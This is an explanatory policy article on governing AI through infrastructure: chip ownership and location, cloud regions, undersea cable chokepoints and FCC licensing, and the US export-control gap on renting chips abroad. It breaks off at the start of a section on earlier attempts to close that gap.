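# Undersea cables, cloud regions and data centers as means of governing AI

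## The chips, buildings and cables that AI depends on

Infrastructure-level control of artificial intelligence (AI) is any rule or power over the specialized chips AI needs, the data centers that house them, the companies that rent them out over a network, or the land and undersea cables that carry the traffic. A model-level rule applies to the AI model itself, the large file of numbers a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. It might require the developer to test the model before release.

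Governments have used control of computing equipment to govern AI since at least October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Since then, cloud companies have cut off customers, American towns have voted against data centers, and researchers have drafted treaties under which inspectors would verify compliance by counting chips and monitoring buildings. Much of this relies on the argument that equipment is easier to see, count and withhold than software. The strength of that argument depends on where AI computation happens and who owns those places.

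### A question on its way to a chip

When someone in Nairobi types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone sends it by radio to a mast, and it then travels as pulses of light through land fibre to the phone company's network. The big public clouds have no AI chips in Kenya, so the question very probably leaves the country. On the coast it reaches a landing station, the building where an undersea cable comes ashore and joins the land network. It crosses the seabed to another landing station in, say, southern France, and continues over land to a data center, a building or campus that houses, powers and cools servers. Light travels through glass at roughly 200,000 kilometers a second, so even a 10,000-kilometer route adds only about a twentieth of a second each way, less time than it takes to compute the answer. The user hardly notices the distance, so a chatbot can serve a country that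 has none of the machinery it runs on.

The data center usually belongs to a cloud region. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes a region as a cluster of interconnected data centers in one area, named after a nearby city. Whoever rents the computing has to choose the region, so here the chatbot's maker chooses it and the person in Nairobi has no say.

Inside the region, software checks the account, finds a server with room and passes the text to a group of AI chips, which are processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. The chips hold the model in memory and produce the answer one word fragment at a time, with one full pass through the model for each fragment. Running a finished model this way is called inference. One such query uses less energy than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, according to *AI data centers*, a digest of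 findings from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size and ownership of AI's physical inputs.

Business customers can often choose where inference happens. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while people are using it, lists what companies already offer. Anthropic lets a customer confine processing to the United States or leave it global, OpenAI lets eligible accounts set a region for a project, and Google adds network perimeters and customer-managed encryption keys. The survey rates this technique as deployable now. A company can therefore already set and log where a computation runs, and a government could require it to do both.

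Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. A 500-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters therefore takes about 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 chip would perform in a tenth of a second at its rated speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second.

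Making a model, which is called training, takes far more computation than running it. The developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts its numbers a little after each batch. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. One H100 would need over 300 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand would need twelve days at their rated speed, but several weeks in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips.

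That amount of work equals a hundred billion of the answers described above, or about a hundred for each of OpenAI's roughly one billion users. Small requests add up, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

Developers keep a training run inside one site or a few linked sites because the chips have to combine their partial results after every step before they can begin the next, and links inside a building carry far more data, with far less delay, than links between cities. Undersea cables therefore matter little during the run. The result is a file, perhaps a terabyte in size, which the developer can copy to regions around the world or publish as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A government that wants to monitor the training of a large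 model has a short list of buildings to watch, but monitoring the model's use means watching hundreds of sites and the network between them.

Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site as of late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI puts it at 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, based on how many low-precision operations its chips can do per second. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) still ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, first on November 6, and it projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

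A large site does not necessarily host a large training run, though. Owners divide sites among users and run many jobs at once, and Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced its models. The single, visible, months-long run assumed in much of the policy literature is a simplification.

### Who owns the chips and where they stand

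Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American firms. These figures are medians from models based on company accounts and analysts' estimates, and the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

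AI developers often use chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google thus supplies a direct competitor of its own AI laboratory. SpaceXAI now does the same with Colossus 1, its first large site, which it owns and Anthropic uses.

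The five leading AI developers use about a third of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, or about 6.1 million in all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million, and Epoch's own figure for Google implies a total nearer 20 million. Much of the remaining capacity ranks advertisements, recommends videos, answers searches or serves other cloud customers. Anyone who hopes to supervise advanced AI by supervising chips therefore has to identify which chips these developers are using.

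Most buyers of computing, except the largest, rent it from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing over a network. American providers supply 75% of the world's cloud services, according to a report that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished. That figure covers ordinary computing as well as AI. Epoch AI considers Amazon, Microsoft and Google almost certainly the three largest clouds for AI, as they are in the market overall. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent lead among Chinese providers.

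The pattern is similar when chips are counted by location instead of owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. The 10% is compatible with the 5% for Chinese ownership because the first figure measures where chips went and the second who bought them, over different periods. Smuggling makes both figures less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's own data centers remain small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

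For the rest of the world, the best map is *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a University of Oxford survey of the public clouds of nine providers, three American, three Chinese and three European, which together hold about 70% of the market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 cloud regions offered AI chips, and those 132 were in just 33 countries. Twenty-four of these countries had chips suited to training, and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

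That leaves about 160 of the 193 UN member states hosting no AI chips in a major public cloud. The same researchers' 2023 census called these countries the "Compute Desert", as distinct from a "Compute North" that can train models on its own soil and a "Compute South" that can mostly only run them. That census also found GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, in the cloud regions of Argentina, Chile and Peru, but they were V100s, a model from 2017. The later list omits them, which suggests that the definition of an AI chip is changing as fast as the chips' locations.

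Both censuses count regions but not the chips in each region, a figure that cloud companies guard closely. The researchers' industry interviewees expected American regions to hold more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. In the table, the United States and China are nearly equal when measured by regions, but the United States has about seven times as much when measured by chips.

| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
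|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Who owned AI compute at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% for the five largest firms alone | just over 5% | under 24%, including smaller American firms |
| Public cloud regions with AI chips (ITPro, on the Oxford study) | 26 | 22 | 84, of which 27 in the European Union |

Region counts also omit private sites such as Colossus 2 and the smaller local clouds that some governments now support as alternatives to the large American providers.

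### Three governments and one building

Hawkins and her co-authors split "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI compute is located in a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that sell the chips. Each level gives a different government leverage.

The country where a site is located has the clearest claim to govern it. It controls the land, the power supply and the police, and it can send in inspectors. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors argue that states with territorial jurisdiction over computing are better placed to impose rules on it than states relying on laws that reach abroad, because other states can contest the enforcement of those laws.

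The second claim belongs to the country where the owner or operator has its headquarters. International law lets a state regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act, and both the United States and China have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever it is stored. To measure how far this authority could reach, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share was 56% by value. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value.

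The numbers are rough. Investment is used as a proxy for computing power, the search for projects ended in the third quarter of 2024, and projects with no identifiable operator make up 36% of the value. Some of those projects may well have American or Chinese operators, so the American and Chinese shares are better read as minimums within this sample. Richardson and her co-authors also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Even so, a government that builds a "national" data center and hires an American company to run it gains less independence than it may appear to.

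The third claim applies to the chip. American export rules cover the most advanced AI chips wherever they go, including chips made in Taiwan and resold by a dealer in a third country, on the ground that American technology went into them. This claim reaches further than the other two, but it gives Washington much less information. A license officer sees the sale but may not know what has happened to the chip a year and three resales later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineer's review of the subject, points out that export controls depend on being able to check the end user after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide either ability.

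Several governments can have power over the same data center. If Alibaba runs one near Jakarta on Nvidia chips, Indonesia has authority over the land and the power supply, China has authority over the owner, and the United States has a say over the chips. A French cloud company using Nvidia chips in France faces only two governments, the French and the American. The Oxford researchers found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign when the test is both home soil and home ownership. Requiring domestic chips as well would almost certainly disqualify the European countries, since Nvidia supplies most of the chips in their clouds.

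*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) lists many machines that are open to remote access, so customers can use the chips over a network without possessing them. A customer's government may have no authority over the building, and the governments that do may not know who the customer is.

### Why compute looks governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the standard case for governing AI through this equipment in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI has three main inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and hide. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is different in four ways.

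AI computing hardware is detectable because large-scale training and deployment take thousands of chips in a big building that draws heavily on the power grid. Epoch AI has used public evidence such as satellite images and permits to locate 99 AI data centers, with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing hardware. In September 2026, when the list stood at 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. That is impressive for a group with no power to inspect sites, but it left more than half unlocated. Epoch mostly looks for sites of 100 megawatts and up, and smaller ones are harder to find. Locating a data center also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

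Computing power is excludable, meaning that suppliers can deny access to it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to ship them, and a cloud company can close a customer's account. Nobody can withhold a published algorithm in this way. The weak point is remote access, because refusing to sell a company chips does not stop it from using chips somewhere else.

Compute can be measured because engineers can count chips and operations. But Ansari reviews the compute thresholds in European and American rules and finds that all of them rely on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent way to check them. FLOP counts also don't capture differences between hardware. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors observe that hardware that excels at one kind of task may do much worse at another.

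There is strong evidence for the last property, a concentrated supply chain. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. These are chokepoints, points in a network that others depend on, that one actor can close, and that are hard to replace. They may not last, as Ansari argues that the period in which concentration makes hardware controls workable is already narrowing, while the more ambitious controls need years of development. For now, the main challenger, Huawei, is far behind. Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

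Sastry, Heim and their co-authors derive three uses from these properties. Visibility is the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance through cloud companies' reports on their largest customers. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom, for example by denying chips to a rival or subsidizing researchers' access to them. Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of the rules, for example by cutting off an offending developer's access to computing power.

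In practice, a policy can serve one of the three uses without serving the others. An American executive order of October 2023 required reports on very large training runs and computing clusters. This requirement provided visibility but little else, and a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Export controls are a strong tool of allocation, but they leave the government poorly informed about where the chips are.

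### Five questions for any lever

Infrastructure controls are usually easy to distinguish from rules about models. Export licenses, building permits and cable licenses regulate equipment, while a duty to test whether a model can help make weapons regulates the model. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP combines the two, because compute triggers duties that concern the model, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Much of "compute governance" likewise uses compute to determine who must comply with rules about models.

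Infrastructure is promising because it could allow verification, which means checking that someone is keeping a rule without relying on their word. Accepting a developer's statement that its model is safe requires trust, while counting the chips in a building, at least in principle, does not. But the number of chips may have little to do with safety, so it is worth asking the same five questions about every governance measure, from cutting a cable to signing an inspection treaty.

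1. Who can use it? One agency in Washington issues export licenses. A county board may hold the only permit a data center needs, and a cable is within reach of any ship with an anchor.

2. What does it let an outsider observe? An outsider here is anyone apart from the party that the rule binds. A thermal image shows that a site is running, and billing records show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Neither shows what the customer's model can do.

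3. What can it stop? Some levers can halt a training run before it starts. Others can only interrupt a service for a few days, or reach a developer after the model is finished, when a copy may already be on thousands of other machines.

4. How do people escape it, and at what cost? They can rent chips abroad, smuggle them, split a job among several providers or find a way to manage with fewer. Hardly any control is airtight. What matters is whether escape costs a developer a few weeks or a few years.

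5. Does it bear on the safety of AI, or only on who has it? If an embargo moves a training run from one country to another, the model that comes out may be just as dangerous as before. The control has changed who owns the danger, which can be a legitimate aim of foreign policy, but it is a different aim from making the model safe.

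## Undersea cables: cutting them and licensing them

Governments have cut, tapped and withheld undersea cables since the age of the telegraph, longer than they have controlled any other equipment AI uses. About 500 cables now carry almost all data traffic between continents, including the questions people send to chatbots from countries that have no AI chips. A government that can close a cable can therefore cut people off from AI, but it is much harder to see how it could use the cable to make AI safer.

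### From the seabed to the server

On the open seabed, a modern cable is about as thick as a garden hose. Most of that thickness is protection around a few pairs of glass fibers, and each pair has one fiber for each direction of traffic. Light fades as it travels, so the cable has an amplifier every 60 to 100 kilometers, powered from shore through a conductor inside the cable. Near the coast, where anchors and fishing gear can damage the cable, builders add steel armor and usually bury it.

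That power equipment is in the landing station. Submarine line terminal equipment, racks of electronics at each end of the cable, converts between light and electrical signals. Replacing these racks can greatly increase an old cable's capacity without any work on the seabed. The racks no longer have to be near the beach. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the cables that land in the United States, notes in the draft order *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026) that they may be in a data center well inland.

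The same cable can have many operators. Owners often sell fibre "dark", meaning that the buyer gets exclusive use of a fibre pair for ten or twenty years and installs its own terminal equipment to light it. The buyer can resell part of that fibre, and several customers can share one pair by each using a different part of the light spectrum. A government may therefore know who laid a cable without knowing who is sending traffic through it.

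Consortia of telephone companies used to build most cables and share the capacity. As late as 2016, companies that run the internet's backbone accounted for most of the demand for international bandwidth. By 2020 Google, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft used two-thirds of it, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography cited by the FCC. These companies, which own most of the world's AI chips, used to rent capacity on the cables that connect to them but increasingly own the cables themselves. Google owns the transatlantic Grace Hopper cable, Meta is planning a 50,000-kilometer system called Waterworth, and Amazon announced its first solo cable in November 2025.

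Four suppliers build most long-distance cable systems: SubCom of the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China, formerly Huawei Marine. About 70 ships can mend a cable, and only about 20 specialize in repairs. The crew locates the break with test signals from shore, hooks the cable with a grapnel, lifts the ends onto the deck and splices in a new length. A repair usually takes one to three weeks.

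### What happens when a cable breaks

The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, counts 150 to 200 cable faults a year, most of them caused by fishing gear and anchors. Hardly anyone notices, because operators move the traffic to other cables, except in places that have few cables or where a repair ship cannot work.

In February 2023 ships severed the only two cables to Matsu, Taiwan-governed islands just off the Chinese coast. Reports blamed a Chinese fishing vessel and a cargo ship. The 14,000 inhabitants had little or no normal internet service for several weeks. A year later three cables broke in the Red Sea while the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking merchant ships. The most likely cause was the anchor of the *Rubymar*, a cargo ship that drifted after a missile hit it. The breaks affected an estimated quarter of European and South Asian internet traffic, and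 repairs took months because repair ships needed permits and safe passage in Yemeni waters.

Such damage clusters around political flash points that also have many cables, according to *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (2026). Sabotage could explain that pattern, but so could careless shipping, which is common in busy, contested straits. Ships linked to China or Russia damaged several cables in the Baltic between 2023 and 2025, but investigators have not proved that anyone ordered it. *Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?*, a policy paper on cable security, concludes that verified sabotage remains limited. This doubt helps a state that wants to hurt a neighbor, because almost any ship can damage a cable with its anchor and its captain can call it an accident.

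### Fifteen cables in one corridor

Isolated faults reveal little about an attack on many cables at once. To estimate the effects of such an attack in *Digital Chokepoints*, the economists Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache (2026) assembled a database of every known international undersea cable since 1850. It covers 1,773 systems totaling 2.7 million kilometers and draws on telegraph censuses, US government lists and commercial records. They then modeled how data moved through the network in 2023.

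In the model, firms buy data from many countries. Each unit of data has a price and also takes time to arrive, and workers lose that time. Carriers choose the quickest route available, but links slow down as they fill:

delay = delay on an empty link × [1 + 0.24 × (traffic ÷ capacity)²]

Data takes 24% longer to cross a link at full capacity than an empty one, and about twice as long when traffic is double the link's capacity. The economists assumed the doubling and estimated the 24% from daily patterns of internet use. Traffic peaks in the evening, which comes at different hours in different countries, while the cables stay the same, so any extra delay at busy times must come from congestion.

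When the economists remove a cable from their model, its traffic moves to longer routes and slows the traffic already there. They recalculate until routes, delays and demand are consistent with one another, then convert the extra delay into lost national income.

The model was checked against several kinds of data that were not used to build it. The easiest test used prices. If carriers charge in proportion to delay, a route with twice the delay should cost twice as much, and quotes for leased lines fit that almost exactly. The hardest test was whether the model chose the right cable. Traceroutes, which record the routers a packet passes through, confirmed 54% of its choices for city pairs with at least five traces, compared with 14% for guesses restricted to the right region. That is a good result given that operators keep their routing private, but the model still often picks the wrong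 cable. Its results for whole corridors are more trustworthy, since a packet that took a neighboring cable still went through the same strait.

| Corridor (2023) | Cables | Share of global data traffic on all of them | Share on the 15 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Channel and British approaches | 44 | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| US East Coast, New York to Virginia | 32 | 20.4% | 19.8% |
| Malacca and Singapore | 29 | 9.7% | 9.2% |
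| Suez, Mediterranean side | 13 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Around Taiwan | 17 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Red Sea | 17 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Losing any one cable does the world almost no harm. Cutting the 15 largest in the Channel or off the American East Coast would leave 20 to 25% of global data flows needing another route, though much of that traffic would find one. When Porcellacchia and colleagues account for rerouting, they find that the most damaging places to lose every cable at once are the Strait of Malacca, the Red Sea and Suez, and a stretch of the Atlantic east of Newfoundland. The Pacific and the seas around China are less sensitive to a local attack because their cables are numerous and spread out.

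Taiwan illustrates the effect of losing cables when traffic can't be rerouted. Its 14 international cables carry more than 99% of its external traffic and have a capacity of about 83 terabits a second. Satellites provide about 2 gigabits a second, roughly 1/40,000 as much. An economic simulation removed every cable in the Taiwan Strait or within 100 kilometers of the island, under the generous assumption that satellites could replace 1% of the traffic. Neighboring countries lost little. Taiwan's loss was more than 2.2, or a little over 2% of national income if the figure uses the same percentage scale as the paper's other maps.

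That may seem low for an island cut off from the world, and the reason lies in the model's assumptions. Firms that lose foreign data use more domestic data instead. For a complete cut-off, the formula for the loss reduces to

loss = η ÷ (ρ − 1) × ln[1 ÷ (1 − s)]

where *s* is the share of a country's data that comes from abroad, weighted by delay, *ρ* measures how readily firms switch between sources, and *η* is the weight of data in production. The estimates put *ρ* between 2.5 and 3.5 and *η* at 0.5. With *ρ* at 3, a 2.2% loss implies that only about 8% of Taiwan's data counts as foreign. Domestic data may be a fair substitute for a foreign newspaper. It is a poor one for a foreign AI model in a country with no chips to run its own, so for AI services the approach probably understates the harm.

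The value of *η*, by contrast, raises the estimated losses. It implies that data accounts for half of the value of production, although countries spend only about 1.3% of GDP on telecommunications. Porcellacchia and colleagues attribute the gap to working time spent obtaining data, and they infer the 0.5 from the markups that dominant sellers of international access charge. Losses rise in proportion to *η*, so using the spending figure instead would make them nearly forty times smaller. The shares of traffic in the table do not depend on *η*.

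### Owning the route

Besides the cruder option of cutting cables, a state whose companies own them can refuse to carry a rival's messages or read those messages in transit. The economists estimate that about 70% of international data flows cross at least one American-owned cable, up from less than 20% in the early 1990s, and that 20 to 30% cross at least one Chinese-owned cable. In 1900, some 65% of the world's telegraph messages went over British-controlled cables.

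The 70% includes every cable in which an American company holds any share, so it overstates what Washington could shut down alone. It is a more accurate measure of who might listen in. Porcellacchia and colleagues also simulated embargoes, in which one country at a time loses the use of every cable that American companies own wholly or partly. The damage is greatest in Central and South America, where alternatives are scarce. A Chinese embargo would do less harm, mostly to China's Asian neighbors and parts of Africa. Europe has more routes, so a threat to close American cables to it would put less pressure on it.

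Both kinds of pressure have precedents. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, the US Navy cut Spain's telegraph links with Cuba, and American censors controlled the remaining line through Key West, Florida. The database records at least 19 attempted or successful cuts in that war. In August 1914, the Royal Navy cut the main cables between Germany and the rest of the world. German diplomats then had to send telegrams through neutral countries on lines the British could read. British codebreakers obtained the Zimmermann Telegram this way. In it, Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and the telegram's publication in 1917 helped turn American opinion toward war.

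The United States has restricted Cuba's cable links by refusing permission rather than by cutting cables. It barred links to the island after the 1959 revolution, and Cuba's first fibre-optic connection, through Venezuela, opened only in 2013. In 2022, US security agencies recommended rejecting an application by the owners of an American cable to extend it to Cuba, because a Cuban state company would be a customer.

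Countries exposed to cable cutting or censorship build their own cables. After 1898, and after Britain censored telegrams during the Boer War, France, Germany and the United States laid far more cable than before, much of it along routes that Britain had dominated. Porcellacchia and colleagues find the same response since 1850. When the number of military disputes in the world rises by one standard deviation, countries on good terms with the dominant power build about 47% more cable, and countries on bad terms with it build about 122% more. These are correlations, and tense decades may differ from calm ones in other ways. Still, they suggest that an embargo works best the first time and becomes less effective as its targets build their own cables, which took Germany and France about a decade.

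### The license as a lever

A country can keep a cable from its own shore without a navy by refusing it permission to land. In the United States, the FCC grants that permission under a 1921 law. It refers applications to a committee known as Team Telecom, in which the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security assess the risks to national security.

The dispute over the Pacific Light Cable Network changed the industry. Google, Facebook and a Hong Kong company planned the cable to run about 12,800 kilometers between Los Angeles and Hong Kong, with branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. In June 2020, when much of it was already on the seabed, Team Telecom recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong connection, citing the Hong Kong company's Chinese parent, Dr. Peng Telecom, and Chinese laws that require companies to help the intelligence services. Google and Facebook applied again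 without Hong Kong, and in December 2021 they signed security agreements that allowed them to use the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. Hong Kong lost a direct link to California, and investors learned that a finished cable could be refused a license because of where it landed and who shared it.

The FCC has since turned case-by-case refusals into general rules. In August 2025 it adopted the first full revision of its cable rules in 25 years, *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025). The FCC now presumes that it should refuse applicants controlled by a "foreign adversary", a legal category that includes China and Russia. New applicants must certify that they will not use equipment on a federal blacklist, and license holders may not lease capacity in a way that lets an adversary-controlled company run its own terminal equipment.

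Those duties applied to holders of cable licenses, and many owners of terminal equipment have no such license. On June 25, 2026, the agency's three commissioners voted to license those owners too. Its announcement, FCC (2026), describes terminal equipment as one of the most vulnerable parts of a cable network. Most owners get a "blanket" license without having to apply. According to the law firm Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime*, adversary-controlled companies don't get one, and any that already own terminal equipment must report on it every year, as must other owners that use blacklisted equipment. In return for the stricter rules, an applicant that meets ten security standards can normally skip the Team Telecom review.

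The 1921 act requires a license to land or operate a cable, and the legal dispute is over what counts as operating one. Microsoft and several trade associations objected that the owner of terminal equipment controls only its own traffic, much as a tenant controls one apartment and not the building. The FCC replied in its draft that a fibre without terminal equipment carries nothing, so whoever lights it operates it. The agency also noted that a company with dark fibre and its own equipment can have what amounts to a private cable to the United States without any security review. This is a fairly good answer to the apartment comparison on security grounds, but it is unclear whether a court would read a 1921 statute so broadly.

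Anthropic brought AI into the proceeding with a January 2026 letter that supported licensing as a way to secure AI computing. It argued that a hostile owner of terminal equipment could switch off or slow down the links AI workloads depend on. The owner could also read traffic that had no further encryption, because the usual encryption between data centers protects data only from one set of terminal equipment to the next. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026) reported that an industry group, the International Connectivity Coalition, told the FCC in May that Anthropic's comments contained technical errors. Both sides were arguing about protecting AI companies from foreign interference, and neither proposed using cables to supervise those companies.

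FCC (2026) published the final rules in the Federal Register on July 27, and they took effect on September 25, except for a long list of sections that the agency delayed indefinitely. One of them is section 1.70003, which in the draft contains the licensing requirement for terminal equipment. The FCC also has yet to survey who owns the equipment. It adopted a one-time information collection for that purpose in 2025 and wrote in the draft that it expected to carry it out "in the near future". INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association of telecommunications companies, asked the agency in August to finish the survey before adding more requirements. The FCC decided to license these companies before it had a list of them, which suggests that even the regulator has limited knowledge of this part of the network.

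China has responded with similar measures. After American pressure moved the contract for SeaMeWe-6, a cable linking Southeast Asia and Europe, from HMN Tech to SubCom, China's three state-owned carriers left the consortium and began a rival cable supplied by HMN Tech. China has also withheld permits for work in parts of the South China Sea that it claims, delaying a cable between Singapore and Japan by several years. Google and Meta now route new cables through Indonesian waters to avoid the area, which costs more.

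*Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* warns that this division could leave everyone with fewer alternatives when something breaks. Tense periods have historically brought extra cable building, which should create more spare routes, but a spare route helps only if its owner is willing to carry the traffic. One of the ten standards for skipping the American review is that the cable must not connect with any cable of a foreign adversary. If two networks don't exchange traffic, each is more fragile than a single network with the same total number of cables.

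### Too little traffic to notice

The rules above govern who may own and handle the equipment, and none of them concerns what the traffic is for. A government that wanted to use its control over cables to stop a dangerous AI model from spreading would have to identify the model in transit.

A one-terabyte model file, or eight trillion bits, can cross an ocean in a little over 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second, a speed that any sizable company can buy. A modern cable carries 500 terabits a second, so the transfer uses one part in 50,000 of its capacity. The cable could carry more than five million such files a day.

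People's use of a model is even harder to spot. An answer of 500 tokens is about two kilobytes of text. If a billion people each received ten such answers a day, the text would average less than two gigabits a second, about as much as 400 people watching high-definition video. The packaging that web traffic needs might multiply that by ten, but the total would still be a tiny share of a single cable's capacity. CSIS's *Safeguarding Subsea Cables* predicts that AI will add to the demand for undersea capacity. That may well be right, because cloud companies copy huge data sets between regions and users upload images and video. This heavier traffic would make a one-terabyte file harder to notice.

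The contents of cable traffic are no help either, because they are usually encrypted. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that American and British intelligence agencies were tapping cables at landing stations and the private links between data centers of Google and Yahoo. The companies responded by encrypting those links. Someone who taps a cable today can usually see only how much data moves, when, and between which networks. An encrypted answer about culturing a pathogen looks the same as one about baking bread. The company that receives the question is far better placed to tell them apart, because it decrypts the question in order to answer it. Even someone monitoring the external link of a single data center has an easier task than someone tapping a cable, because they know whose building they are watching.

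The remaining option is to close the cable. In a country without AI chips, this would cut off most AI services, but also banking, video and other traffic, and the models would keep running abroad for everyone else. Text answers might still get through by satellite. If all 23 million people in Taiwan received ten a day, the text would come to about 43 megabits a second, a fiftieth of the island's present satellite capacity. A government could therefore keep AI available to its officials by rationing satellite capacity. A country that has chips and a copy of the model needs no cable, and stopping it would take something closer to Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, which *Undersea Cables and the Material Politics of Digital Connectivity* (Vatanparast 2026) mentions.

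Developers can also avoid the cables by carrying data on a plane. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center to train it. The engineers returned with the model's parameters and other data, a few hundred gigabytes in all, which would fit on a single drive.

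At ten gigabits a second, 80 terabytes takes about 18 hours to send. Over a 100-megabit connection it takes 74 days, so either a slow line out of China or a wish to avoid attention would be reason enough to fly. Some retellings put 80 terabytes on every drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes, which would take 44 days even on the faster line. Whatever the amount, the data went by plane, so cable regulators had no transfer to observe or refuse. The engineers still needed someone in Malaysia to rent them the servers.

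## The US rule on renting chips abroad

The engineers' employer would have needed an American license to buy those servers in Malaysia or anywhere else. But until November 2026, US export rules generally let data centers outside China rent advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. Officials and lawmakers in Washington spent almost three years on proposals to close that gap before one took effect.

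### Why renting escaped the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations apply to the item itself, so they still cover a chip after it changes hands. A shipment out of the United States is an export, a shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and a change of user or use inside one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Any of these can require a license. If a dealer in Singapore sells a server to a firm in Kuala Lumpur, which then passes it to another firm in the city, the first deal is a reexport and the second is an in-country transfer.

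At first, the need for a license depended mainly on where the chip was going. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* also required a license to ship advanced chips to a company in any country if that company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. A Chinese firm could no longer get around the controls by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary.

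In a rental, though, the chip stays where it is and only data moves. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. The agency similarly took the view that no export occurs when a foreigner uses a program on an American server but cannot download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology.

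That position was reasonable in 2009, when the machine or the program was usually what needed protecting. A company training an AI model has little need to own the machine. It needs several months of computing time, after which it can download the finished model as a file.

### Earlier attempts

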